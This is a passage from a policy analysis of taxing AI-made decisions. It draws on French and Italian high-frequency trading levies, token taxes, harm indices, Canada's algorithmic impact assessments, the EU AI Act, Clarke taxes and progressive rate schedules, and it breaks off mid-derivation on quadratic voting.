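France and Italy already tax something close to machine decisions. High-frequency traders use programs that place stock exchange orders and cancel or change them a fraction of a second later. Both countries tax these cancelled and changed orders once they exceed a set share of a trader's orders for the day.

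According to the *French Financial Transaction Tax Guidelines* (2026) from AMAFI, a French financial industry association, the tax covers systems in which an algorithm sets the parameters of an order, including whether to place it, when, at what price and for how many shares. Coverage does not depend on whether the program learns or is intelligent. The law excludes programs that only look for the best way to carry out an order. A decision tax could similarly list the parameters of a welfare ruling, such as whether to pay, how much and from what date, and depend on who or what set them.

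| | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2012 | March 2013 for shares, September 2013 for derivatives |
| Rate | 0.01% | 0.02%, then 0.04% from January 2026 |
| Taxed portion | Cancelled or changed orders above 80% of the day's orders | Cancelled or changed orders above 60% |
| Time limit | Half a second | Half a second |
| Reach | Firms operating in France that trade for themselves | Orders on Italian markets |

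The Italian threshold comes from CMS's *Tax Connect Flash Italy Financial Transaction Tax*, and Salvadori (2018) describes the restriction to Italian markets. The Local's *Italy imposes tax on high-frequency trading* (2013) reported the start of the derivatives stage and called Italy the first country to impose such a levy, which was true for derivatives but not for shares. DWF's *2026 budget law key tax changes* and Diritto Bancario (2026) report that the rate recently doubled.

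Suppose a trading desk places orders for a million shares worth €50 each and cancels 900,000 of them almost at once. In France, the 100,000 cancelled shares above the 80% threshold are taxable. They are worth €5 million, so the desk owes €500. Italy's threshold is 60%, so 300,000 shares are taxable and the desk owes €6,000 at the 2026 rate. If the desk cancelled only 800,000 shares, it would owe nothing in France.

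The French tax has raised almost nothing. In *Amendement n° I-1499*, which he later withdrew, Labaronne (2018) cited a February 2014 government inspection report that put the yield below €100,000. Naegelen (2023), in *visant à élargir l'assiette de la taxe sur les transactions financières*, a report for the National Assembly's finance committee, put it at zero.

Traders can avoid the tax in several ways. Labaronne explained that they could wait slightly longer than half a second, or keep their cancellations just under 80%. In Naegelen's example, a trader orders 100,000 shares and cuts the order to 25,000 a tenth of a second later, cancelling only 75%. The tax authorities also judge a desk's speed in each share by the median delay over the previous month, so a desk could make slightly more than half of its cancellations slowly and the rest as fast as it liked.

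The tax also has large exemptions. Market makers, who continually offer both to buy and to sell, pay nothing, although Naegelen notes that they do most high-frequency trading. Foreign branches of French companies are exempt too. Labaronne reported that the great majority of high-frequency orders for French shares came from abroad, beyond the reach of the tax. Naegelen blames the tax for moving this trading abroad, but doesn't separate the trading that moved from trading that was never in France.

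France's tax on orders that don't go through seems unlikely to have worked as a corrective tax. It raised nothing, which could mean that traders stopped doing what it taxed, but they could easily carry on untaxed. France's main tax on share purchases, introduced on the same day, raised €766 million in 2013 and almost €1.9 billion in 2022. It applies to completed purchases of shares in large French companies, wherever the buyer or broker is.

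### What happened to the markets

The effect of the levies on cancelled orders is hard to separate from that of the much larger taxes on shares that both countries introduced at the same time. Naegelen reports that French trading volume fell by 10% to 20% in the first months, or closer to 10% after allowing for the usual quiet periods in August and December. *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022) found that the main effect on trading in France was short-lived.

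Coelho (2014), in *Dodging Robin Hood*, compared taxed shares with similar untaxed ones before and after the French and Italian reforms, using mainly Dutch shares for the French case. High-frequency trading on regulated exchanges reacted most. Coelho's draft put the elasticity of this trading at about −135, and a later abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against a financial transactions tax* (2015), put it at about −9. An elasticity of −9 means roughly that a 1% rise in the cost of trading reduces this trading by 9%. Such a large revision is a reason not to rely much on either figure, but even the smaller one implies that fast automated activity shrinks or moves quickly when a government taxes it.

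Capelle-Blancard (2017), in *Curbing the growth of stock trading*, studied three changes in Italy between 2011 and 2013. In April 2012 the Italian exchange began charging traders who placed very many orders for each completed trade. Italy then introduced a tax on shares in March 2013 and one on derivatives in September. Using German firms and small Italian ones for comparison, Capelle-Blancard found no meaningful effect on volatility or liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price). But trading outside the exchanges, where Italy taxed share purchases at about twice the rate, fell substantially.

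In *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, Friederich and Payne (2015) reached a different conclusion about the exchange's 2012 fee. In the most heavily traded stocks, the number of shares on offer at the quoted prices fell sharply, and trades moved prices more across the affected stocks. A comparison group of stocks from across Europe showed no such change. The gap between buying and selling prices stayed the same, so the two studies may disagree partly because they measured different aspects of liquidity.

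The Oslo exchange introduced a similar fee with better results. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that traders placed fewer orders per trade, while liquidity and volatility hardly changed. They credit the fee's design, which encourages traders to keep offering to buy and sell.

A charge on machine behaviour can change that behaviour without much damage, at least when an exchange that sees every order sets the rules. A decision tax would be harder to apply. Exchanges automatically record the time, price and size of each order, and a cancellation is unambiguous. French traders still found ways around the definitions, and a welfare decision has many more features to dispute.

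### Counting tokens instead

Some people would avoid these disputes by taxing tokens, which a bill in the US Congress also proposes. In *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose adding a percentage tax to what model providers charge for tokens. They argue that governments could measure tokens with existing systems and tax them in the user's country instead of the data centre's.

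The paper gives the job of checking to cloud companies, which rent out the computers that models run on. These companies already record how much computing power their customers use. The checks would have up to three stages, and only the last would require access to the inside of the model:

1. In a black-box check, the cloud company compares the token count that the model provider reports with independent usage logs.
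2. If that fails, the government charges a norm-based rate, which assumes that the provider used the average number of tokens for that type of model.
3. If that fails too, the provider has to open its model to outside auditors in a white-box audit and show them how it generated the text.

Black-box checks are unreliable because the provider knows far more than the checker. The same sentence can be split into tokens in several valid ways, so a provider can report the lowest count. It can also secretly run a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Many models also produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, which the checker can't see. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on hidden statistical marks in the text, on ways to estimate the reasoning from questions and answers, and on secure areas in chips that could confirm the token count.

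The norm-based rate copies an idea from Norway, which taxes oil companies on an official price so that they can't save tax by reporting cheap sales to their own affiliates. For AI, officials would still have to know which model the provider ran, which the provider can hide. An independent commission would have to update the averages constantly and set separate ones for different languages, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. The norm also creates an incentive problem. If it were 6,000 tokens for a welfare claim, a provider that used 3,000 would be taxed on twice what it used, and one that used 20,000 would try to report 6,000.

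White-box audits would give better answers, but companies would resist showing outsiders their most valuable secrets. Irwin and colleagues would therefore use these audits only as a last resort. But they also write that governments would need them at present, because the other two stages remain "unsolved problems". The paper's "high" rating for how easily officials could audit a token tax therefore seems optimistic.

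The scheme is also weak because the cloud company and the model provider are sometimes the same firm. The paper would apply the same duties to the combined company, which would then be checking itself. France's share tax is a partial precedent for private collection. Euroclear France, the private firm that keeps the central record of share ownership, collects most of it. Naegelen reports that Euroclear received only €321,623 for this in 2022, which is very cheap. But France's Court of Auditors complained in 2017 that checks were inadequate, and that neither Euroclear nor the tax administration knew how many transactions were taxable.

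Even a perfect token count would be a poor measure of a decision's importance. Suppose the welfare agent uses 6,000 tokens per claim, or 30 billion a year, at an invented price of $5 per million. The tokens would cost $150,000 and the tax on them would be $15,000, about a third of a cent per ruling, compared with $409,000 under the decision tax in the earlier example. A publisher that generated 30 billion tokens of romance novels at the same price would owe the same token tax as the contractor that rules on every welfare claim in the country.

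The contractor might not owe even the $15,000. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, and they say a chatbot sold by one business to another would be exempt. The contractor buys tokens to sell a service to the ministry, so its purchases look like a business expense. Some of the most powerful uses of AI also involve business purchases, since banks, insurers and employers buy models to make decisions about other people.

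A token tax would also charge more for careful decisions, because an agent that reconsiders a doubtful refusal may use ten times as many tokens as one that accepts its first answer. The tax is a reasonable way to charge for computing, but it is poorly suited to discouraging the careless use of power.

### Models on private hardware

If an operator downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, there are no cloud records or provider bills. Irwin and colleagues treat this as a core problem for their plan. They suggest that governments keep an international register of advanced AI chips, and that researchers look for ways to build usage reporting into the chips.

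A register might identify a company with thousands of chips, but a system can hold a lot of power with far fewer. Processing five million claims a year at 6,000 tokens each takes about 950 tokens a second, which a single well-equipped server can handle with a mid-sized model. The government would have to track individual servers, including old ones that change hands, to find a machine that rules on a whole country's welfare claims.

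Decisions can be counted wherever the model runs, which is an advantage over tokens. The claimant receives the same letter whether the model ran in a large data centre or in the contractor's basement, and the ministry knows how many claims it sent to the contractor. But the letter doesn't show whether a machine or a person made the decision, and a contractor that wanted to avoid the tax would say that its caseworkers made it.

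The tax office could check the payroll to see whether a company has enough staff to have reviewed its decisions. If a proper review takes twenty minutes, five million claims need about 1.7 million hours of work, or a year's work for roughly a thousand full-time caseworkers. A contractor with thirty employees couldn't have reviewed them all. This check would be less useful against a bank with thousands of staff, since any of them might plausibly have read the file. The tax office would then have to go back to planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

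## Measuring the scope and social impact of a decision

Once the tax office knows which rulings the welfare agent made, it has to work out how much each one counts. A rate that rises with "impact" doesn't settle this, because "impact" can mean how many people a decision reaches, how much it changes their lives for better or worse, or how much harm it does.

### Reach, change and harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the agent's five million claims is worth $2,000 a year. The agent grants 200,000 valid claims that the caseworkers it replaced would have wrongly refused, and wrongly refuses 100,000 that they would have granted. It decides the rest as they would have.

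The agent reaches five million people and changes the outcome for 300,000 of them, by $600 million in total. It harms 100,000 people, who lose $200 million. But if other claimants' gains count against those losses, it does no net harm, because claimants as a group are $200 million better off. The contractor's tax bill for the year could be very large or zero, depending on which of these measures the law uses.

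A tax on reach also applies to good decisions. Suppose a health ministry's AI system decides which towns get the first ten million doses of a vaccine, and far fewer people die than under the old plan. At ten cents per person reached, its operator owes $1 million, the same as the operator of a careless system. A tax on change is even worse here, because the operator of a system that copied the old plan would owe nothing, while the operator of the better system would be taxed for each life it saved.

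A tax on harm spares the vaccine system, but it also spares concentrated power that does no harm. If the welfare contractor corrected its agent until it made no mistakes, the harm and the tax would both fall to zero, even though one firm would still decide every claim in the country. A record of past harm also doesn't capture the risk that the contractor will change the model next month. The RAND measures of who can settle an outcome come closer to measuring power itself, but they describe institutions and don't put a price on individual rulings.

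Measuring change and harm also requires a baseline. In the first year, the tax office can ask former caseworkers how they would have ruled on a sample of claims, but ten years later there may be few of them left to ask.

### A harm index

Avi-Yonah and colleagues would tax an AI system's income at a rate that rises with its score on a harm index. The company that owns the system would measure the harm, and the US Internal Revenue Service would audit the result. Each kind of application could have its own measures. For a chatbot, these might be the percentage of its answers that are hallucinations (false statements the model makes up), which can defame people, and the range of copyrighted work it uses.

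Avi-Yonah and colleagues prefer an index to lawsuits because lawsuits are slow and expensive. Someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime usually has to sue alone, since each false statement is different. A case over Google's scanning of books lasted a decade, and by the time Google won in 2015, it dominated its market. An index would need only a statistically sound estimate of the overall harm, without a verdict on any particular answer. They also considered taxing the data that AI systems use, but concluded that data is a poor proxy for harm, because more data may mean more copying but can also make hallucinations rarer.

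Welfare rulings suit an index fairly well. An auditor could pick 10,000 rulings at random and have experienced caseworkers redo them. At twenty minutes each, this would take about 3,300 hours, or about a year's work for two people. If 2% of the agent's rulings were wrongful refusals, as in the example above, the sample estimate would typically fall between about 1.7% and 2.3%. The caseworkers would disagree about some claims, but they would all be applying the same law.

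The copyright measure is much weaker. Courts have not settled when AI companies' use of copyrighted work is unlawful, so a company could pay a higher rate for years for something that a judge later allows. Hallucination rates depend heavily on the test questions. A chatbot that rarely makes mistakes about capital cities may make many about local politicians, and a company that designs its own test has a good reason to ask about capital cities. Similarly, if the index counted successful appeals, the welfare contractor could reduce the count by making it harder to appeal.

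Another problem is that the index sets only the tax rate, while the tax base is still income. Suppose the contractor earns $10 million a year and its wrongful refusals raise its rate from 10% to 40%, adding $3 million to its tax bill. If correcting the agent would cost $5 million, the contractor will pay the tax and leave the errors uncorrected. Those errors cost claimants $200 million, which a true Pigouvian tax would charge to the contractor.

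Avi-Yonah and colleagues write that their tax would ideally raise no revenue, because companies would remove the harm to avoid paying. This is a sensible goal for a tax on harm, but a tax that raised no revenue could not fund shared AI infrastructure.

### How far ESG raters disagree

The harm index is modeled on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which investors widely use to judge how responsibly companies behave. Avi-Yonah and colleagues call these ratings well established, but the agencies that produce them often rate the same company differently.

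Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that six leading agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. At the average, one agency's ratings account for less than a third of the variation in another's.

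To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories. Differences in measurement caused 56% of the disagreement. One agency might judge how a company treats its workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue. Differences in scope, such as whether a rating covers lobbying at all, caused 38%. Only 6% came from the weights that agencies gave to each category. They also found a halo effect, in which a company that scored well in one category tended to get good scores from the same agency in the others.

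A tax law could end the disagreement by prescribing a single formula, but legislators would still have to choose between several reasonable ones. Suppose one welfare contractor wrongly refuses 2% of claims and corrects each mistake within a week, while a second wrongly refuses 1% and takes a year. The second has the lower error rate, but its mistakes leave claimants without money for a total of 52 weeks per hundred claims, compared with at most two for the first. Contractors would be taxed under whichever formula legislators chose, whereas investors who dislike one ESG rating can use another.

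Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standard ESG ratings for a similar reason. They argue that a standard would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. They still see value in the present ratings, and find that the scores contain information about stock returns. Berg (2025) expects the disagreement to persist because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome, whereas credit raters can eventually see whether a borrower repays or defaults.

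An index of social impact could work if it measured only wrongful refusals, which, like loan defaults, are easier to define and count than "governance". If it also covered dignity or fairness, raters would probably disagree about the same decision, as ESG raters do about the same company.

### Canada's points system

Canada already scores the impact of automated decisions, though it doesn't tax them. Since April 2020, new systems that federal departments use to make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests have had to comply with a directive that requires an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the version in force in May 2026. A department answers 65 questions about risk, which are worth up to 169 points:

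| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The department also answers 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, about what it has done to reduce the risk. If it gets at least 80% of those points, it can take 15% off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75%, and Level IV covers anything higher.

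The level determines what the department must do. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. Level I systems need no peer review, while Level II systems need either a review by at least one expert or publication of their specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. A Level III system needs approval from the department's top official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of the cabinet. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 added more detailed questions and strengthened the accountability of senior officials.

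Canada forbids its departments to make the autonomous decisions that a decision tax would charge most for. If officials actually make the final decision at Levels III and IV, the tax would not apply at those levels. Canada's impact assessment is broader than the tax would be because it also covers systems that only assist an official (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*).

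The points would be an unreliable basis for a tax. Questions about data carry more points than questions about impact, so a system with all 52 impact points and no others would score 31%, which is only Level II. In practice, a system with that much impact would get points elsewhere too, but precautions can still lower a system's level. Suppose the welfare agent gets 95 points, or 56%, which puts it in Level III. If the ministry can show 62 points' worth of precautions, the score drops to about 81, or 48%. That moves the agent to Level II, where an official no longer has to make the final decision.

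Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This may be harmless in a planning exercise, but a tax based on the score would give contractors a financial reason not to find out the answer.

The score is also a weak measure of scope. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists a question about the proportion of clients the system will apply to, but no risk question about their number. The proportion would be the same for a system that handles all 300 applications for a rare fishing licence and one that handles all five million welfare claims. The Secretariat does suggest reviewing an assessment more often when a system affects many people.

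### An assessment in practice

Employment insurance offers a real case that resembles the welfare agent. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts the about 300,000 requests made each year to recalculate benefits. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases where it expects no change and give its staff more time for the rest.

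The system scored 30 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire, which put it in Level I. Eighteen of the points came from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information or connects to other computer systems. The department answered that the stakes were not very high and that the people affected were not particularly vulnerable. It expected "little to no impact" on their rights, dignity, health or economic interests. It justified its answers on reversibility, rights and dignity with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog.

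These answers may be reasonable, since most recalculations probably don't change much. But the department also reported that the model identifies claims with no change correctly 90% of the time, and that the worst case was a person who was owed more but whose claim the model marked as unchanged. If that figure means one in ten closed cases was wrong, closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 people on the wrong benefit. Staff check some closed cases at random and recalculate any claim that a person asks about. But a person who receives no letter about a closed case may not know to ask, and a tax that counted formal notices wouldn't count the decision.

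The department had no tax to avoid when it filled in the form, but it did have a backlog, and a higher score would have brought more requirements. A private contractor whose tax bill depended on the score would have a stronger reason to give optimistic answers.

It is hard to tell how well the scheme works overall. Federal agencies had published only 22 assessments by August 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The government's first AI Register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Many of these systems make no decisions about the public and need no assessment, so the gap doesn't prove that departments are breaking the rules. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed the whole register and found that departments use 86% of the systems internally. Entries describe what the technology can do, but give much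 less information about how much discretion staff keep, what training they need and how uncertain the system's results are. A tax office would need all this information to tell whether a person had really made a decision.

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) notes that officials have revised the assessment's criteria and scoring several times. Such revisions are good practice in an experiment, but if the score set a tax rate, each one would change what operators owed, and operators would lobby over the points assigned to every question.

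### The European Union's risk classes

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into classes instead of scoring them. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. Uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring and deciding who gets public benefits or loans, carry duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. For some other systems, including chatbots, the main duty is to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, and most of the rest carry few duties or none. As passed in 2024, the Act applied most of the high-risk duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as welfare decisions.

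Avi-Yonah and colleagues suggest that a harm index could borrow the EU AI Act's risk classes without its bans. The classes would help decide which decisions to tax, because an operator can't easily report a welfare ruling as a film recommendation. But they depend on what a system is for rather than how much it is used, so an agent that rules on 200 claims for a small town is in the same class as one that rules on five million. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, takes reach into account by placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A decision tax could test both purpose and reach.

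### The Clarke tax

Economists can measure more exactly what one participant's influence costs the others by using a tax that Edward Clarke proposed in 1971. Under a Clarke tax, everyone taking part in a group decision reports how much money each option is worth to them, and the group chooses the option with the highest total. Anyone whose report changed the outcome then pays what the change cost everyone else.

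Suppose three towns share an AI agent and must choose between version A and version B. Compared with B, version A is worth $50,000 more to the first town, $30,000 less to the second and $10,000 less to the third. In thousands of dollars, the total for A is

50 − 30 − 10 = +10,

so the towns choose A. Without the first town the total would have been −40, and the other two would have chosen B. The first town's report therefore cost them $40,000, and it pays that amount. It still comes out $10,000 ahead. The second and third towns pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them.

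For any number of options, a participant pays

(the most the others could have had without it) − (what the others get from the option chosen).

Honesty is the best strategy because a town's report affects whether it wins but not the price it pays for winning. If the first town claimed that A was worth only $45,000 to it, A would still win and the town would still pay $40,000. If it claimed $35,000, A would lose and the town would miss out on a $10,000 gain. If A were really worth $35,000 to the first town, exaggerating its value to $50,000 would make A win, but the town would pay $40,000 and end up $5,000 worse off. The second town could block A by exaggerating its loss to $41,000, but it would then owe $40,000 for avoiding a loss of only $30,000.

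This works only if the towns act alone. Suppose the second and third towns agree that each will claim to lose $60,000. B now wins by a wide margin, and the first town is overruled. Neither the second nor the third town pays anything, because B would still have won without one of them.

The revenue is also a problem, because the towns can't share it. If half of the first town's payment went to the second town, the second could claim to lose $35,000 instead of $30,000. A would still win, but the first town would pay $45,000 and the second would collect $22,500 instead of $20,000. The money has to go to someone outside the decision. A national fund for shared AI infrastructure might work, provided the towns got little of the money back.

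The Clarke tax charges a party for getting its way against other people's wishes. Like a tax on harm, it fails to measure the power to do so when nobody happens to object. If the second and third towns had also slightly preferred A, the first town would have paid nothing, even though its $50,000 would have outweighed almost any objection from them.

### Clarke taxes among machines

Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed the Clarke tax as a way for automated agents to agree on what to do. Agents usually have to negotiate because their preferences are private. If honesty is every agent's best strategy, they can instead report their preferences and let a program calculate the result.

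In one worked example, three agents share a table of coloured blocks, and each wants a different arrangement. Each move costs one unit, and the agents choose among six possible arrangements. If the agents value only arrangements that fully meet their goals, the third agent gets its way and pays a tax of 3. If they also value arrangements that partly meet their goals, the third agent still wins but pays 1.5. If they value each arrangement by how many moves they would still need to reach their goals, the group chooses a compromise one move away from everyone's goal, and nobody pays. The dispute is the same in all three cases, but the tax depends on how the agents value the outcomes. It can measure the cost to others exactly only after someone has decided how to value those outcomes, which is also where ESG raters disagree most.

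The list of options also matters a great deal, as it did for the care-home board. Ephrati and Rosenschein show that if the program that draws up the list goes too far in picking the best option itself, an agent can gain by lying about its goals. To avoid the revenue problem, they suggest dividing the agents into separate voting groups and paying each group's taxes to agents in other groups. Agents without money could pay by doing work for others later, though an agent that kept joining new groups might never settle its debts.

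They returned to the idea in later papers. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* points out that agents under a Clarke tax cannot keep their preferences private, and that a central agent has to count the votes. That agent would hold a lot of information and power. In *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* (1996), they apply the tax to agents from different builders, each free to design a machine however they like. AI agents from competing companies are in roughly this situation when they deal with each other, and they might use such a tax when negotiating over delivery slots or shared computers.

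A Clarke tax suits welfare claims badly. Suppose a contractor uses an AI agent to decide claims, and could save $2 million a year by having it refuse doubtful ones more readily, while claimants would lose $3 million. In principle the tax would charge the contractor $3 million for making the change, so it wouldn't make it. But somebody would have to ask millions of claimants how much they would pay to prevent the change, and most of them don't know whether their claims would be doubtful. Many are also poor, and might offer little to prevent something that would hurt them badly. Above all, a person's right to a benefit should depend on the law and the facts, not on whether the benefit is worth more to them than to taxpayers.

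### Scoring the welfare agent

The measures differ most in what happens when the contractor corrects its agent. The table compares the agent that wrongly refuses 100,000 claims with the same agent after the contractor has removed those errors:

| Measure | With the errors | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 5 million people | 5 million people |
| Change from caseworkers' rulings | $600 million | $400 million |
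| Harm to wrongly refused claimants | $200 million | None |
| Harm index | Higher rate | Lowest rate |
| Canadian assessment | Probably Level II or III | Probably the same |
| EU class | High-risk | High-risk |
| Clarke tax | Unknown without claimants' valuations | Unknown without claimants' valuations |
| Amount at stake | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The last row is a compromise between reach and change. It counts the amount each ruling settles, so a $2,000 claim counts as $2,000 whether the agent grants or refuses it. The ministry already knows the size of each claim, so the tax office wouldn't need to guess what a caseworker would have done. The contractor couldn't lower its bill by refusing more people, and the tax on an agent that ruled on address changes would be close to zero.

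This measure fits a tax on concentrated power better than a measure of harm does, but it has drawbacks. It gives the contractor no reason to correct its errors, so appeals and compensation would have to do that. It would still tax the good vaccine allocation unless the law exempted it. It also works only where a decision has an obvious money value. A visa or a place in a care home has none, so legislators would have to set one, perhaps by treating every visa decision as equivalent to a benefit of a certain size. The published figure would be arbitrary, but harder for an operator to manipulate than its own estimate of the harm it does.

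## How the rate would rise with impact

Once every decision has an impact score, a tax office can set a proportional tax, which charges the same amount for each point, or a progressive one, which charges more per point as an operator's total rises. The tax has to be progressive to discourage concentration, but the usual argument for taxing harm supports a proportional one.

A wrongly refused $2,000 benefit costs the claimant $2,000 whether the AI agent that refused it decides 200 claims a year or five million. A Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm caused, would therefore charge a large operator and a small one the same for that refusal. Charging the large operator more can increase the harm. Suppose a large contractor wrongly refuses 1% of claims and a small one 3%. If a progressive tax leads a ministry to move a million claims from the large contractor to the small one, wrongful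 refusals among those claims rise from 10,000 to 30,000.

The argument for a progressive rate is that some dangers grow faster than the number of claims. Suppose any contractor's model has a 1% chance each year of a fault that spoils all its rulings. On average, a single contractor with five million claims would spoil 50,000 rulings a year, the same total as fifty independent contractors with 100,000 claims each. But if one of the fifty fails, the ministry can see that its refusals differ from the others' and reassign its claims. If the only contractor fails, the ministry has no other contractor to compare it with or to take over its claims. The ministry also can't credibly threaten to fire it.

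How steeply the rate should rise depends on how fast these dangers grow, and nobody appears to have estimated that. For a related problem, competition authorities use a rough measure called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares of a market. A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and fifty equal firms score 200. If the danger from a dominant AI system also grew with the square of its share, the right marginal rate would rise linearly with that share. Under the harm index that Avi-Yonah and colleagues propose, the rate would instead rise with the harm a system does, whatever its size.

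### An invented schedule

Suppose one impact point stands for $1 million in benefits settled, so that the welfare agent, which settles $10 billion a year, has 10,000 points. An invented schedule makes the first 100 points free and charges $1 for each of the next 900 and $5 for each point after that. The contractor owes $900 on the middle band and $45,000 on the top one, or $45,900 in all. That is less than a cent per ruling, so a real tax would need much higher rates to change anyone's plans. The shape of the schedule still shows what happens when the contractor splits its agent into equal parts and puts each in a separate company:

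| Companies | Points each | Tax each | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $45,900 | $45,900 |
| 2 | 5,000 | $20,900 | $41,800 |
| 5 | 2,000 | $5,900 | $29,500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $900 | $9,000 |
| 100 | 100 | $0 | $0 |

Each extra company saves $4,100 until there are ten, because it moves 1,000 points out of the top band, 900 into the middle band and 100 into the free band. After that, each saves only $100. If a shell company costs $1,000 a year to run, the contractor will stop at ten and save a net $27,900. A higher top rate would discourage concentration more strongly, but it would also give the contractor more reason to avoid the tax by splitting.

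A proportional charge of $4.59 a point would raise the same $45,900 from the original contractor, and splitting would save nothing. But it would also give the ministry no reason to divide the work among ten independent contractors, which the progressive schedule should encourage. Under that schedule, the tax office has to allow the lower tax when the work is divided among independent contractors, but not when it is divided only on paper.

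The schedule would also discourage mergers. Two contractors with 1,000 points each pay a total of $1,800, but would pay $5,900 if they merged. That may be good if they are competing for the same ministry's work, but is less clearly so if they want to merge because neither can afford to test its agent properly alone.

### Adding up the points

The tax office could stop the contractor from multiplying its allowances by adding up points across several systems before it applies the schedule. It could add up everything that belongs to one owner, everything that runs on one underlying model, or everything that concerns one task, such as ruling on welfare claims. The table shows the total tax in five situations, each with 10,000 points divided equally among any separate systems:

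| Situation | No adding up | By owner | By model | By task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contractor, one model, one task | $45,900 | $45,900 | $45,900 | $45,900 |
| Ten shell companies of one owner, same model and task | $9,000 | $45,900 | $45,900 | $45,900 |
| Ten unrelated contractors, same model and task | $9,000 | $9,000 | $45,900 | $45,900 |
| Ten unrelated contractors, ten models, same task | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $45,900 |
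| One owner, ten models, ten tasks | $9,000 | $45,900 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

Adding up impact by owner would stop people from lowering their rate by splitting agents among shell companies. British corporation tax has a similar rule, under which companies under common control share the profit thresholds that set their rate. The approach would be easier to apply if tax offices knew who owned every AI agent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposed "A-corp", a company that AI systems would run and people would own. Founders would have to disclose the people who ultimately benefit from it, and the public record would show every change of ownership. A contractor that ran its agent through fifty A-corps would then still have a single allowance, unless it recruited other people to pose as owners.

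Adding up points by owner doesn't show when ten unrelated contractors have all bought the same model. Adding them up by model does, but it makes each contractor's tax depend on which models other firms use. Suppose a contractor with 1,000 points is the only user of a model and owes $900. If a second contractor of the same size adopts that model, the two owe $5,900 together, or $2,950 each if they split the bill equally. The first contractor's tax has more than tripled without any change on its part. It may switch to a worse model because fewer firms use it.

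What counts as one model is also hard to say. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like a single agent is often many running copies of several models. The welfare contractor could have one model read the files, another argue for the claimant and a third make the ruling. It could also retrain the third slightly and register the result as a new model. The tax office might give two models the same thousand old claims and treat them as one if they agreed on nearly all of them. The claims would have to be doubtful ones, because any two competent models will agree about a claimant who plainly qualifies.

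If decisions are added up by task, the total tax is $45,900 however many independent contractors share the welfare claims, so dividing the work doesn't lower it. Tasks might be more useful for measuring an operator's share. A firm that decides all 300 applications for a rare fishing licence has complete control of a very small field, and legislators could decide how much that should matter. But the contractor would have a reason to argue that housing, disability and child benefits are three separate tasks.

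Adding up rulings by owner seems to be the minimum for any progressive schedule. Adding them up by model as well would catch more of the concentration the tax is aimed at, but only if operators had to record which model made each ruling and the office had a defensible way to decide whether two models count as the same.

### Quadratic pricing

The bands in the invented schedule are arbitrary. Economists have studied another rising price for influence in much more detail, and they can prove that it leads to good decisions in some circumstances. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) describes quadratic voting, in which people buy as many votes as they like on a proposal and pay the square of that number in dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. The eighth vote adds $15 to the total, and the sixteenth adds $31. The organisers then divide all the money equally among everyone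 who could vote.

An example adapted from Posner and Weyl shows why a flat price doesn't work. A project would be worth $1,000 to one woman and cost each of 21 neighbours $50. The neighbours would lose $1,050 in total, so the town would be better off without it. Suppose votes cost $1 each and everyone thinks that one more vote changes the chance of approval by one percentage point. A vote is then worth $10 to the woman and 50 cents to each neighbour. She buys many votes and they buy none, so the project goes ahead.

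Under quadratic pricing, a person who already has v votes pays about 2v for each further vote, or the same rate for part of a vote. If u is what the outcome is worth to her and p is the chance that one more vote decides it, she gains pu from that vote. She stops buying when the cost equals the gain, which gives

2v = pu, so v = pu/2.

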